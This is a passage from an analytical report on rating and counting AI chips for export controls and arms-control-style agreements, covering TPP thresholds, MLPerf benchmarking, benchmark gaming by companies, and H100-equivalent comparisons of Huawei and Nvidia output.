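The testing may also have been a way to collect money from these sales. The government wanted a quarter of the revenue, but the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia's chips are made in Asia, and CNAS points out that if they have to pass through an American laboratory on the way to China, the government can charge a 25 per cent import tariff when they enter the United States.

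### The sum in the November 2026 rule

All the limits described so far applied to single chips or computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last week of the Biden administration, would have capped exports to whole countries. Most countries that were neither close allies nor under an arms embargo would each have had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year would not have counted toward the allocation.

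The AI Diffusion Rule set up something very close to the ledger a treaty would need, except that the capped countries had no say in their caps. Partner countries and chip companies protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

The rule that withdrew it has a sum of its own. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. These are the numbers of chips that reach the limit:

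| Chip | TPP | Chips that add up to 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 574 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 333 |

Until then, renting computing power had been mostly outside export controls. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its regulations did not cover providing cloud computing. A Chinese company that could not import H100s could therefore rent them in Singapore. The bureau states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to close this gap.

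Only the computing power provided to these customers counts towards the 12 million, so a data centre with 100,000 H100s can rent 750 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the limit.

The operator also can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between "linked data centers". For example, it might rent out 500 H100s at each of three sites to Chinese customers. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, but if the sites are linked, the total is 23.7 million and the supplier needs a licence. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as ones networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they sell to these customers from the rest. That is legal, but there will be arguments about whether sites are linked. A national total avoids these arguments because it does not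 matter which building a chip is in.

One problem with using the sum in a treaty is that it covers only chips on the control list. Six thousand H20s come to 14.2 million TPP, but they would presumably add nothing to the sum because the H20 is below the limits in entry 3A090. A chip just above those limits would count in full.

The other is time. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.79 million chip-hours, or 57 days on 2,048 H800s. Those chips total 32.4 million TPP, nearly three times the new limit. But a company that rented 758 H800s, just within the limit, could have done the same training in about five months.

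A data centre's operator also needs a licence if, after the chips have arrived, it starts to provide more than the limit to Chinese companies, even if it had nothing to do with the original export. Operators already over the limit had 90 days to get a licence.

### What supporters, industry and Beijing say

Supporters of the controls mostly accept TPP and worry about enforcement. CNAS argues that the January rule's safeguards are almost impossible to enforce, because a Chinese buyer can pass chips on or rent them to the armed forces, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the security services. It also regards the volume cap as a statement of current policy, because the administration can change it or approve exports above it at any time.

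Companies have complained that the controls are complex and lose them sales. When the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on the 2022 rule, one respondent objected that only a small group of experts could understand it. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. The bureau denied that the rule was so hard to follow but simplified the calculation after long discussions with its industry advisers about the limits. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent.

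Industry also wanted more warning. The bureau replied in 2023 that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. The Commerce Department imposed the November 2026 rule without prior notice and comment (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can comment until January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that they focus on the 12 million threshold and how the rule adds up linked sites.

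Beijing rejects the whole arrangement. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes the Foreign Ministry calling the November rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States applies its law to business between other countries. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry threatens countermeasures and asks for a return to consultation.

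Neither ministry complained about TPP or how Washington calculated it. This does not imply acceptance, because Beijing has no reason to argue about the arithmetic of a rule it considers illegitimate. It would start to care about the formula only if its own total depended on it.

China has also restricted American chips. CNAS reports that in January 2026 Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and that the government told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". The government did not publish a rule or a performance limit, so outsiders could not tell which chips it would object to next.

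### What one state's rating shows about an agreed one

The US experience is good evidence that the technical side of rating chips is manageable with existing ways of measuring computers. Companies calculate total processing performance (TPP) from their own specifications, laboratories can check it on a sample, and lawyers can add it up for a data centre with different models of chip. Officials have also written rules on linked sites and changes of use.

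This history is much weaker evidence that rivals could agree on ratings. The United States chose the formula, and when the H20 turned out to be more useful than the formula suggested, it only had to send Nvidia a letter. Under a treaty, it would have had to persuade China that a chip both sides had already rated should count for more, and China might have refused or asked for something in return.

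Published specifications would also be less reliable under a treaty. Nvidia had to tell its customers what the H20 could do, but a Chinese company that sells only to Chinese data centres could give foreigners different figures from the ones it gives its customers.

The one better precedent in this history is the 2006 formula for rating computers, adjusted peak performance. Russia was a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus, when the group agreed on the formula. The United States and Russia therefore both accepted it, including its contestable weights of 0.9 and 0.3, and later accepted higher limits several times. But the formula governed members' exports and didn't limit the computers they could own. Russia exported hardly any supercomputers, so it gave up very little by agreeing. China, which would have to be part of any serious agreement on AI chips, has never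 been a member of the group.

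## Industry benchmarks as a way to agree on chip performance, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, rival chip makers have compared their products several times a year through MLPerf, a set of tests in which they run the same AI programs and check each other's results. The method works because a company wants a high score and its competitors try to stop it from getting one unfairly. Rival governments have rarely had to agree on how fast a computer is, and a state under a cap on computing power would, unlike a company, want its own chips to score low.

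### What MLPerf measures

A benchmark is a standard task that people run on different machines to compare their speed. A small group of researchers and engineers launched the MLPerf benchmarks in May 2018 with the backing of Google, Intel, AMD, China's Baidu and others, according to MLPerf's *Press Releases* (2019). They hoped competition on a clear measure would speed up AI hardware. The non-profit consortium MLCommons now runs the tests. MLCommons (2026) counts more than 125 member organisations and over 90,000 results.

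The training tests measure how long a system takes to train a particular model to a set level of accuracy. Without the accuracy target, a company could finish quickly by using very low-precision numbers and end up with a poor model. Training also starts from random values, so the time varies between runs and submitters have to repeat each test. Dell Technologies lists three runs for a large language model and 40 for a test on medical images.

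The inference tests measure how fast a trained model produces answers. In the "offline" scenario the system gets all the questions at once. In the "server" scenario they arrive at irregular intervals and the system has to answer within a time limit, and the "interactive" scenario has a tighter limit. NVIDIA reported these speeds for the DeepSeek-R1 model in April 2026, in tokens (pieces of words) per second:

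| Scenario | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Offline | 2,494,310 |
| Server | 1,555,110 |
| Interactive | 250,634 |

Differences in the number of chips may explain some of the tenfold gap. But a chip does much less total work when it has to respond to each user quickly, so a treaty would have to specify the response-time limit as well as the model.

Most entries are in the "closed" division. Each test's specification fixes the exact model version, the input data, the data preparation and the required accuracy (AIwire, 2025). In the "open" division, companies may change the model, which lets them demonstrate new ideas but makes the results useless for rating chips.

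### From entry to published result

Suppose the maker of the Oak, one of the two invented chips from the earlier examples, wants to publish a training result. A May 2024 version of MLPerf's submission rules describes the process.

The company registers and starts attending meetings at least eight weeks before the deadline. Its engineers take MLPerf's sample program, rewrite it for the Oak and tune the settings the rules let them change. They run the test the required number of times and upload an encrypted package with their code, the logs and a description of the machine. The deadline is 1 pm California time on a Friday, and half an hour later every submitter receives a summary of everyone's scores.

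Competitors spend the next week looking for faults. Each company has to review at least one other submission, and the organisers pair companies with similar numbers of results. A competitor who objects to the Oak's result must cite the lines of code and the rule they break. Audit results are due by the end of that week. For inference, these include the results of compliance tests that companies run on their own machines. A company must explain any possible problem its tests show.

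In the second week the Oak's maker answers the objections, and a committee that includes all the submitters tries to reach "grudging consensus". If it can't, the submitters vote. Each submitter has one vote, even on its own result, because the rules rely on a balance of interests instead of excluding people with a conflict of interest. Ties are broken by a chair from outside the submitting companies, or by a random number generator if no such chair is able and willing to vote.

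In the third week, the company can make corrections, copy training settings that worked for its rivals, or withdraw its result by Wednesday afternoon. MLPerf publishes the results and the code on the following Wednesday, 26 days after the deadline. Any member of MLCommons can still object later, and if the objection has some merit, the organisers appoint an investigator with no stake in the matter.

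The United States and the Soviet Union argued about the SS-25 for years in a commission that could not decide anything. Rival companies in MLPerf settle disputes faster, partly because a majority can overrule the company that submitted a result, and that company can then withdraw it. In a treaty with two members, every disputed vote would be a tie, and neither government would accept a random number generator as the tiebreaker.

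### The rounds of 2026

MLPerf published two inference rounds and two training rounds in 2026. *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026) counted 24 organisations and five new processors in the inference round of 1 April. The September 2025 round had 27 organisations (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results*, 2025).

Companies enter the tests that suit them. In April, Google stayed out and AMD skipped the DeepSeek-R1 test, according to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* called the results only partly comparable because Nvidia, AMD and Intel had picked different models, scenarios and system sizes. AMD entered the DeepSeek-R1 test in September and came first. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that AMD used 512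 of its MI355X chips, while Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems had 288. Because AMD used nearly twice as many chips, its first place is weak evidence that its chip is faster.

The training round of 16 June added a test based on DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia reported that 8,192 of its chips completed the test in 2.02 minutes. In the next training round, on 16 November, Nvidia was the only company with results on every test. Koparkar (2026), writing for Nvidia in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, lists systems of up to 10,240 chips and entries from 20 partner organisations. Google (2026) published ten results, some on its own Ironwood chips and some on Nvidia's.

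None of these accounts mentions a result for a Huawei chip or any other Chinese accelerator, so MLPerf offers no ready-made comparison of the H100 with the Ascend 910C, although several of its tests now use Chinese models. The training results of July 2020 did include an early Huawei chip, the Ascend 910, entered by a research institute in Shenzhen.

### Higher scores from the same chips

MLPerf scores can rise a long way without any change to the hardware, because engineers keep finding better ways to schedule the work and move data around the chip. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, ran up to 2.7 times as fast in April 2026 as in September 2025. HardverFokusz.hu reports that by September 2026 Nvidia had gained up to another 1.6 times through software. These are best cases and may come from different tests, but if both gains applied to the same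 test, its score would have more than quadrupled in a year.

Suppose a treaty had rated this chip by its September 2025 score, and a state held 100,000 of them. By April 2026, a new test could have raised the state's total to the equivalent of 270,000 chips, even if it had acquired no more. Its total TPP would not have changed, because software does not affect a chip's peak speed.

TPP may not give the better answer here, because the state really could do up to 2.7 times as much of that kind of work. If the cap is meant to limit what a country can do with AI, the higher figure is more accurate. But an owner can't undo the software improvement, so it would have to retire more than 60 per cent of its chips to get back to its old total. Governments need to be able to plan around a rating fixed by treaty, which is a good reason to rate the hardware and deal with software separately.

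Scores also depend on who does the tuning. In April 2026 Red Hat, a software company, entered Nvidia's B200 in a test using a model that handles images and text, and beat the best result for the newer B300 by 50 per cent. But NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* found that AMD's partners came within 4 per cent of AMD's own results. Those partners sell AMD's chips and presumably had its help and software, so outsiders can reproduce a score fairly closely when the maker wants them to.

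### Ageing tests and InferenceX

A benchmark that stays the same for long enough stops resembling what people do with the chips. It also gives companies time to write software that is good at the test and little else. The research firm SemiAnalysis makes both complaints in *About InferenceX*, which says that participants often submit software built specially for a benchmark.

SemiAnalysis runs its own alternative, InferenceX, which began in 2025 as InferenceMAX. The tests originally ran every night, but the number of combinations of chip, model and software grew too large, so SemiAnalysis now repeats a test when something changes, such as the driver or the software version. It publishes the script and log for every result, so anyone with the same hardware can rerun the script.

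One of its tests, AgentX, replays the pattern of real coding sessions, in which an AI agent sends long messages, waits and starts helper agents. The rules fix the length of each answer and keep the recorded pauses. A run must last at least 15 minutes, and the program marks shorter runs as invalid.

MLCommons accepts part of the criticism, that six-month rounds are too slow for a market in which new models appear every few weeks. In March 2026 it demonstrated MLPerf Endpoints, to which companies can submit peer-reviewed results at any time. Endpoints reports speed at many load levels instead of as a single number. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists AMD, Google, Intel, Krai and Nvidia as the first participants.

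That is more realistic, but it makes a single rating harder to choose. Nvidia's figures for its new Vera Rubin chip and the older GB300 illustrate the difficulty. In training, Vera Rubin was up to twice as fast per chip. In the September inference round, a 72-chip Vera Rubin system was 95 per cent faster than the GB300. The Endpoints results, for the Kimi K3 model running at at least 50 tokens per second for each user, were as follows:

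| | Chips | Tokens per second | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | 32 | 41,414 | 1,294 |
| GB300 | 48 | 2,210 | 46 |

By this test, one Vera Rubin equals 28 GB300s. Nvidia prefers to compare the two by electricity use, which gives a ratio of about 11. The Vera Rubin result is provisional, and MLCommons had verified only the GB300 result. Even if review halves the Vera Rubin score, one state could still defend a rating of 2 and another a rating of 14, both taken from the same company's published results.

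InferenceX's constant updating would also be awkward in a treaty, because a government needs to know what its total will be next month. InferenceX could be more useful as a warning system. If a chip's score doubled while its rating stayed the same, the parties would have a reason to discuss the rating.

InferenceX tests chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, but no Chinese chips. Lack of Chinese interest doesn't explain the absence, since Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu are all among its listed supporters and most of the models it runs are Chinese.

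### The Intel results that SPEC disqualified

The best-documented recent case of tuning for a benchmark involves ordinary processors rather than AI chips. In early 2024 the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) marked more than 2,600 published results for Intel processors as non-compliant. SPEC is an industry body that has published processor tests since the late 1980s, and MLPerf's founders took it as a model.

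The fault was in Intel's compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor. One of SPEC's tests converts documents between formats. SPEC found that the compiler sped up that test with an optimization based on advance knowledge of the test's code and data, which would help few other programs. The processors did the work correctly, but a customer who bought one for its score would not have got the same speed from their own software.

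One inflated test can noticeably raise an overall score. SPEC's main score for whole-number arithmetic is the geometric mean of ten tests, which means multiplying the ten results and taking the tenth root. If a company doubles its speed on one test and leaves the other nine alone, its overall score rises by a factor of

2^(1/10) = 1.072,

or about 7 per cent. SPEC had accepted some of these results more than a year earlier, although its members are largely competitors with every reason to look for such tricks.

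A state under a cap could use the same technique for the opposite purpose, with a compiler that recognises the official test and slows the chip down. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars until 2015. Its software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Regulators approved the cars for years, and the company admitted the practice only after outside researchers had measured emissions on the road. The equivalent of a road test for chips would be to measure speed on the owner's real work, which most owners would refuse to show.

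### Why Chinese centres left the TOP500

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, based on how fast they solve a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Owners run the test themselves and decide whether to submit the result. Chinese machines held first place from 2013 until 2018, and in November 2019 China had more than 220 systems on the list, the most of any country.

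By then the TOP500 list had begun to matter politically. In April 2021 the United States put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on a trade blacklist, saying they supported China's military. Later that year Chinese researchers published a simulation they had run on a new Sunway supercomputer at more than a billion billion operations per second, which suggested that the machine was among the fastest in the world. The machine did not appear on the TOP500 in the years that followed. By November 2024 the list had only 63 Chinese systems, partly because older ones had dropped off and few new ones had replaced them.

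The usual explanation is that the centres feared drawing further American restrictions. That fits the timing, but it can't be the only reason, because the researchers still disclosed the Sunway's speed in a paper that won a major prize. They seem to have been willing to reveal a figure when they gained something from it.

The Shanghai company Biren published MLPerf inference results for its BR104 chip in September 2022. The United States introduced its controls on AI chips the following month and blacklisted Biren in October 2023. Nothing suggests that the benchmark caused either step, but other Chinese companies then had little to gain by publishing their own results.

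The TOP500 therefore illustrates the risk of relying on voluntary tests. It is less relevant to a treaty, under which each side would receive the other's figures in exchange for its own. If untested chips counted at the highest rating, a side would also be worse off for not testing its chips.

### When a low score is the better one

Some of MLPerf's rules would work equally well for states that wanted low scores for their own chips and high scores for the other side's. Others would fail because they only guard against inflated scores.

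| MLPerf rule | Under a cap |
|---|---|
| Every closed entry uses the same model, data and accuracy target | Still works |
| Submitters publish their code | Still works if the other side can get the chip |
| Competitors review each entry | Still works, but reviewers have to look for missing speed |
| A training run may not reach its target in far fewer steps than the sample program | Does not catch a deliberately slow run |
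| A chip shown before it goes on sale must later score the same or better | Accepts a first score that was far too low |
| MLPerf corrects a published result if the fix lowers it by more than 5 per cent | Ignores errors that made the score too low |
| A company may withdraw a result before publication | Lets a state hide a high score |

The rule on training steps shows the one-sidedness most clearly. Its purpose, according to Dell Technologies, is to catch entries that learn faster than the reference program, and there has never been a need to catch entries that learn too slowly.

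MLPerf's committee may also overlook errors that change performance by less than 2 per cent and do not affect the ranking. That is sensible for marketing, but if two states each had a cap of 2 billion TPP, 2 per cent of each cap would be 40 million TPP, or 2,500 Oaks.

Review by the other side would remain the strongest of these protections, but it would be harder because slow code may only lack an improvement that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a competitor can identify a shortcut in the code, as the Intel case showed. Nvidia's engineers were trying their best in September 2025, and their results still fell short of what the chip could do by a factor of up to 2.7. A state that submitted a chip at half its real speed could therefore plausibly claim that its engineers had done their best.

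A state could also lower its score by arguing for a test that its chips run poorly. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns against judging Google's chips by gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model. Part of the model works on blocks of numbers 64 wide, while Google's chips multiply in grids of 256 by 256 and fill the unused space with zeros. In the worst case, three-quarters of the grid's width would be wasted. Google objects because this makes its chips look slow. A government that owned many of them under a cap would benefit from the low score, so it would argue for gpt-oss-120B on the accurate grounds that the model is popular and representative.

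The obvious fix is to let both sides tune the software and use the highest score either gets. A state would then gain nothing by submitting a slow result if its rival could beat it. Red Hat's result with the B200 shows that another company can outscore the chip's maker. US regulators already use the highest figure when a chip has several TPPs, and START counted a new type of missile at or above its tested maximum.

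A rival trying to raise a chip's rating would need the chips, the manuals and plenty of time. InferenceMAX also had help from the vendors. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* describes how SemiAnalysis asked AMD and Nvidia for their recommended settings and found bugs in both companies' software, some of which people at the vendors fixed overnight. Huawei's engineers would be unlikely to help an American team raise the 910C's rating in this way. Under the US guidance of May 2025, the Americans might also need their own government's permission to use the chip.

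Simpler tests would leave less room for skill or sabotage to affect the results. Google Cloud recommends measuring separately how fast a chip multiplies large dense matrices, reads its memory and exchanges data with other chips. In its example, two hypothetical chips have advertised speeds of 2,500 and 2,000 TFLOP/s, but both reach 1,800 when they multiply matrices. The first would have a TPP 25 per cent higher for the same useful speed, so its owner could fairly argue for using the measured figure. Matrix multiplication is a few lines of mathematics that engineers on both sides understand, so it is a better starting point for a joint test of the H100 and the 910C than any of MLPerf's full models.

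## H100-equivalents and the draft AI agreements, 2025 and 2026

Peak speed in matrix multiplication is also the basis of the most detailed draft agreement on AI chips, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI, an American research group, expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. In the draft, Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. They measure groups of chips in H100-equivalents, but they add up the ratings for each cluster rather than each country.

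### The limit of 16 H100-equivalents

The draft's unit is the SXM version of the H100. Any other chip's rating is its total processing performance (TPP) divided by the SXM's TPP of 15,824.

A group of chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,184 TPP, is a "covered chip cluster" and must be in a declared, monitored facility. Two servers with eight H100s each are just within the limit, and three in the same building exceed it. The November 2026 US export threshold is 47 times as high. Chips in different places form one cluster if they work on a task together, or if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres.

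The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise, since a lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the point at which training needs approval under the draft. A banned training run would take them far too long to be practical. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000, but that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They still suggest that the limit might have to come down to 8.

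The draft sets no ceiling on a country's total, so an error in a rating has a limited effect. If the formula underrates a chip by 10 per cent, some owners can run one or two more without monitoring, but their country gains no extra allowance. A national total could follow, because the draft lets its governing council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The draft does not specify whether that limit would be in chips or in H100-equivalents.

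Each country would also have to register its covered clusters by location, chip type and quantity, and update the register every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, much as START counted an empty launcher as holding a missile.

### Why the draft puts speed first

Scher and colleagues rank speed above other measures because they mainly want to limit training, and they define those limits as a number of operations. Speed multiplied by time gives that number, so a cluster's rating shows roughly how long it would need to exceed a limit. Memory size and bandwidth do not convert into operations in this way.

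The draft counts training operations slightly differently from how it rates chips. An H100 has the same TPP at 8 bits as at 16, but the training limits count each 8-bit operation as a full operation. A developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 can therefore reach the ban's threshold in half the time.

Putting speed first has a weakness because training increasingly involves inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and learns from the ones that score well. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that AI development may be moving away from the methods their limits assume.

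A second limit covers any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. It is meant to prevent someone from spreading a banned training run over many small clusters. The table shows how many chips of each model an owner could run without monitoring under each limit. It assumes a dense 16-bit speed of 800 TFLOP/s for the Ascend 910C.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Most chips by speed | Most chips by memory |
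|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 106 | 13 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 288 | 4 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 128 | 19 | 10 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 | 31 | 8 |

The memory limit greatly affects the H20, whose usefulness American officials underestimated when they looked only at its arithmetic performance. It also affects Huawei's chips more than most of Nvidia's. An owner of 910Cs could run the equivalent of 8 H100s without monitoring, half the 16 allowed to an owner of H100s. China might call this unfair, although the extra memory does make the 910C more useful.

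Another version of the draft appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for a halt. This version has no memory limit, so it would leave 106 H20s unmonitored. It also rates the H100 at 990 TFLOP/s instead of 989, so the basic unit differs slightly between two texts by the same organisation.

### Who could change a definition

The draft gives control to an Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. The council decides by consensus. A technical body proposes changes to definitions, and either member can veto them. Other countries that join the agreement have no veto, though the council may invite some of them to its discussions.

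The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can act alone to make urgent changes to the training limits, the size of a covered cluster and the boundaries of banned research. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them.

The formula for rating chips is not on that list. If engineers discovered that one model was twice as useful for training as expected from its TPP, the Director-General could cut the cluster limit from 16 to 8 the same day, but this would also affect the owners of every other chip. On a plain reading, doubling the rating of that one model would need both governments' consent, and the government that owned most of those chips could refuse.

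The definition also does not specify whose speed figures to use in the formula, which would matter most for chips whose makers publish little. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and leave many details, including the exact definition of an AI chip, to later annexes.

### What other verification proposals assume

Most other proposals, such as the chip registries suggested by Shavit and by Fist and Grunewald, are for finding chips or checking what they do. They assume inspectors can tell specialised AI chips from other hardware. They need a list of chip models, but they can work without deciding how many 910Cs equal one H100.

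Monitoring mechanisms built into the chips could be used to prove where a chip was or what it was doing, but the parties would still have to agree on how much it counted. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that developing mechanisms able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years.

### Rival ratings of the Ascend 910C

Estimates of the 910C's TPP range from 0.76 to 0.81 of an H100's. The higher figure assumes 800 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, and CNAS's forecasts imply the lower one. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts Nvidia's B200 at three times the speed of the 910C. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so this also implies that a 910C is roughly 0.76 of an H100.

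DeepSeek's researchers reached a lower figure by running AI models on the chip. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* reports that the 910C achieved 60 per cent of the H100's inference performance. The result was better than the researchers expected, and they thought hand-tuned software could improve it.

The 910C gets a higher rating when chips are rated by memory. It can move about 3,200 gigabytes per second to and from memory, compared with the H100's 3,350, and it holds 60 per cent more data than the H100.

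| Measure | 910C relative to an H100 | 100,000 910Cs count as |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's inference result | 0.60 | 60,000 H100s |
| TPP | 0.76 to 0.81 | 76,000 to 81,000 H100s |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.96 | 96,000 H100s |
| Memory capacity | 1.60 | 160,000 H100s |

Under a cap, China would argue for 0.60 and could cite DeepSeek, its best-known AI company. The United States would answer that DeepSeek's result measured the software of the time as much as the chip. Both would be right. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek also tried to train a model, R2, on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia chips. The 910C was worth very little to DeepSeek for that job, but better software could change that without any change to the chip.

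A single inference figure also does not show how much the result depends on the number of users. TMTPost's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* ("The hardware gap is 5.7-fold, the measured gap only 2.7-fold", 2026) compares Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT with the B200. The figures are approximate because they were read off charts published by DeepSeek, but the test settings were the same for both chips.

| Users per chip | 950DT, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | 950DT relative to B200 |
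|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

With eight users, both chips have arithmetic capacity to spare, so the B200's greater speed is of little use. With 256, the B200 far outperforms the other chip. The author infers from the speed DeepSeek's users get that the service runs at around 64 users per chip. At that load, a fair rating for the other chip would be 47 per cent of a B200. A rating based on the two chips' 8-bit speeds would be 18 per cent, which China would prefer.

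Epoch AI has tried to combine these aspects of performance in its Inference Performance Index, published on 9 November 2026. The index compares chips by their arithmetic speed, their memory, and how fast they exchange data with other chips (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Such an index would probably place the 910C closer to the H100 than TPP does, because the 910C nearly matches the H100 in memory bandwidth and exceeds it in memory capacity.

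Later that month, Li used the index and data on chip sales to estimate that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing speed had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of speed therefore supported about 77 per cent more agent capacity than a year earlier, an increase that a treaty capping only speed would not have covered.

This is a good argument for looking beyond TPP, but the index would be a risky basis for a treaty. The two governments would have to agree on how much weight to give memory and communication. TPP is cruder but would give them less to dispute. The index also measures inference, whereas the MIRI draft mostly restricts training.

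### Adding up Huawei's and Nvidia's chips

Analysts already use H100-equivalents to compare companies and countries. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. By then the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, but the unit can remain useful after the chip falls out of use, as long as its value stays fixed.

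The value is not fixed yet. Epoch AI compares chips by 8-bit speed in its chip sales data, but it used TPP in its September 2026 study of Huawei. It estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. The table gives their total, calculated from Epoch AI's production figures, counting each 910C as 0.81 of an H100.

| Chip | Number | Rating in H100s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
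| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.81 | 348,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | 0.59 on average | 889,000 |

With the 910C at 0.76, the total would be about 868,000. Epoch AI's own figure, 880,000, lies between the two.

The ratings of the two newer chips are also open to dispute. Epoch AI gives them 1,000 TFLOP/s at 8 bits, but TMTPost lists an official figure of 804 for the 950DT, and the two models have the same processor. A rating of 804 would make each chip worth 0.41 of an H100 and reduce Huawei's total by about 106,000 H100-equivalents, or 12 per cent. Under a cap, China could then make more than 250,000 extra chips.

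Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100-equivalents, or an average of 3.9 per chip. The size of Nvidia's lead depends on the counting rule. The bandwidth row below is a rough calculation from Epoch AI's figures.

| Counting rule | Huawei | Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip counts as one | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 4 to 1 |
| Memory bandwidth, in H100s | about 1.2 million | about 20 million | about 18 to 1 |
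| TPP, in H100s | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 to 1 |

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, summarise the gap between the two companies as roughly 25-fold. The estimates are uncertain, but even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges Huawei would reach only 6 per cent of Nvidia's total.

These figures are for two companies in one year, not for two countries' holdings. Nvidia sells chips worldwide, and a real national ledger would also include chips from earlier years and from other companies, such as Google and AMD on the American side and Cambricon and Alibaba on the Chinese side. The example still shows how the choice of counting rule affects the comparison. American analysts' scores for armoured divisions had a similar but much smaller effect.

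### Equal caps and freezes

Suppose the two countries agreed to each cap yearly production at Huawei's 2026 level, and that these two companies were the only producers.

| Equal cap | Chips Nvidia could make | Nvidia's H100-equivalents | Huawei's H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million chips | 1.5 million | 5.8 million | 0.88 million |
| 880,000 H100-equivalents | about 226,000 | 0.88 million | 0.88 million |

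The United States would prefer to count every chip as one. Under that rule, it would have to cut production by three-quarters but would still produce more than six times as much computing power as China, and its lead would be larger if Nvidia made only its fastest model. China would prefer ratings, which would force Nvidia to cut its output by 96 per cent. Washington seems very unlikely to accept that. A higher cap would require smaller cuts from the United States, but it would not restrict China until Huawei caught up.

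Under a freeze, each country would stay at its existing level, and the preferences would probably reverse. A freeze by rating would preserve America's 26 to 1 lead in computing power for as long as the treaty lasted. A freeze by number would preserve only its 4 to 1 lead in chips, so China could replace its chips with better ones. If they ever became as good as Nvidia's, the lead in computing power would also shrink to 4 to 1.

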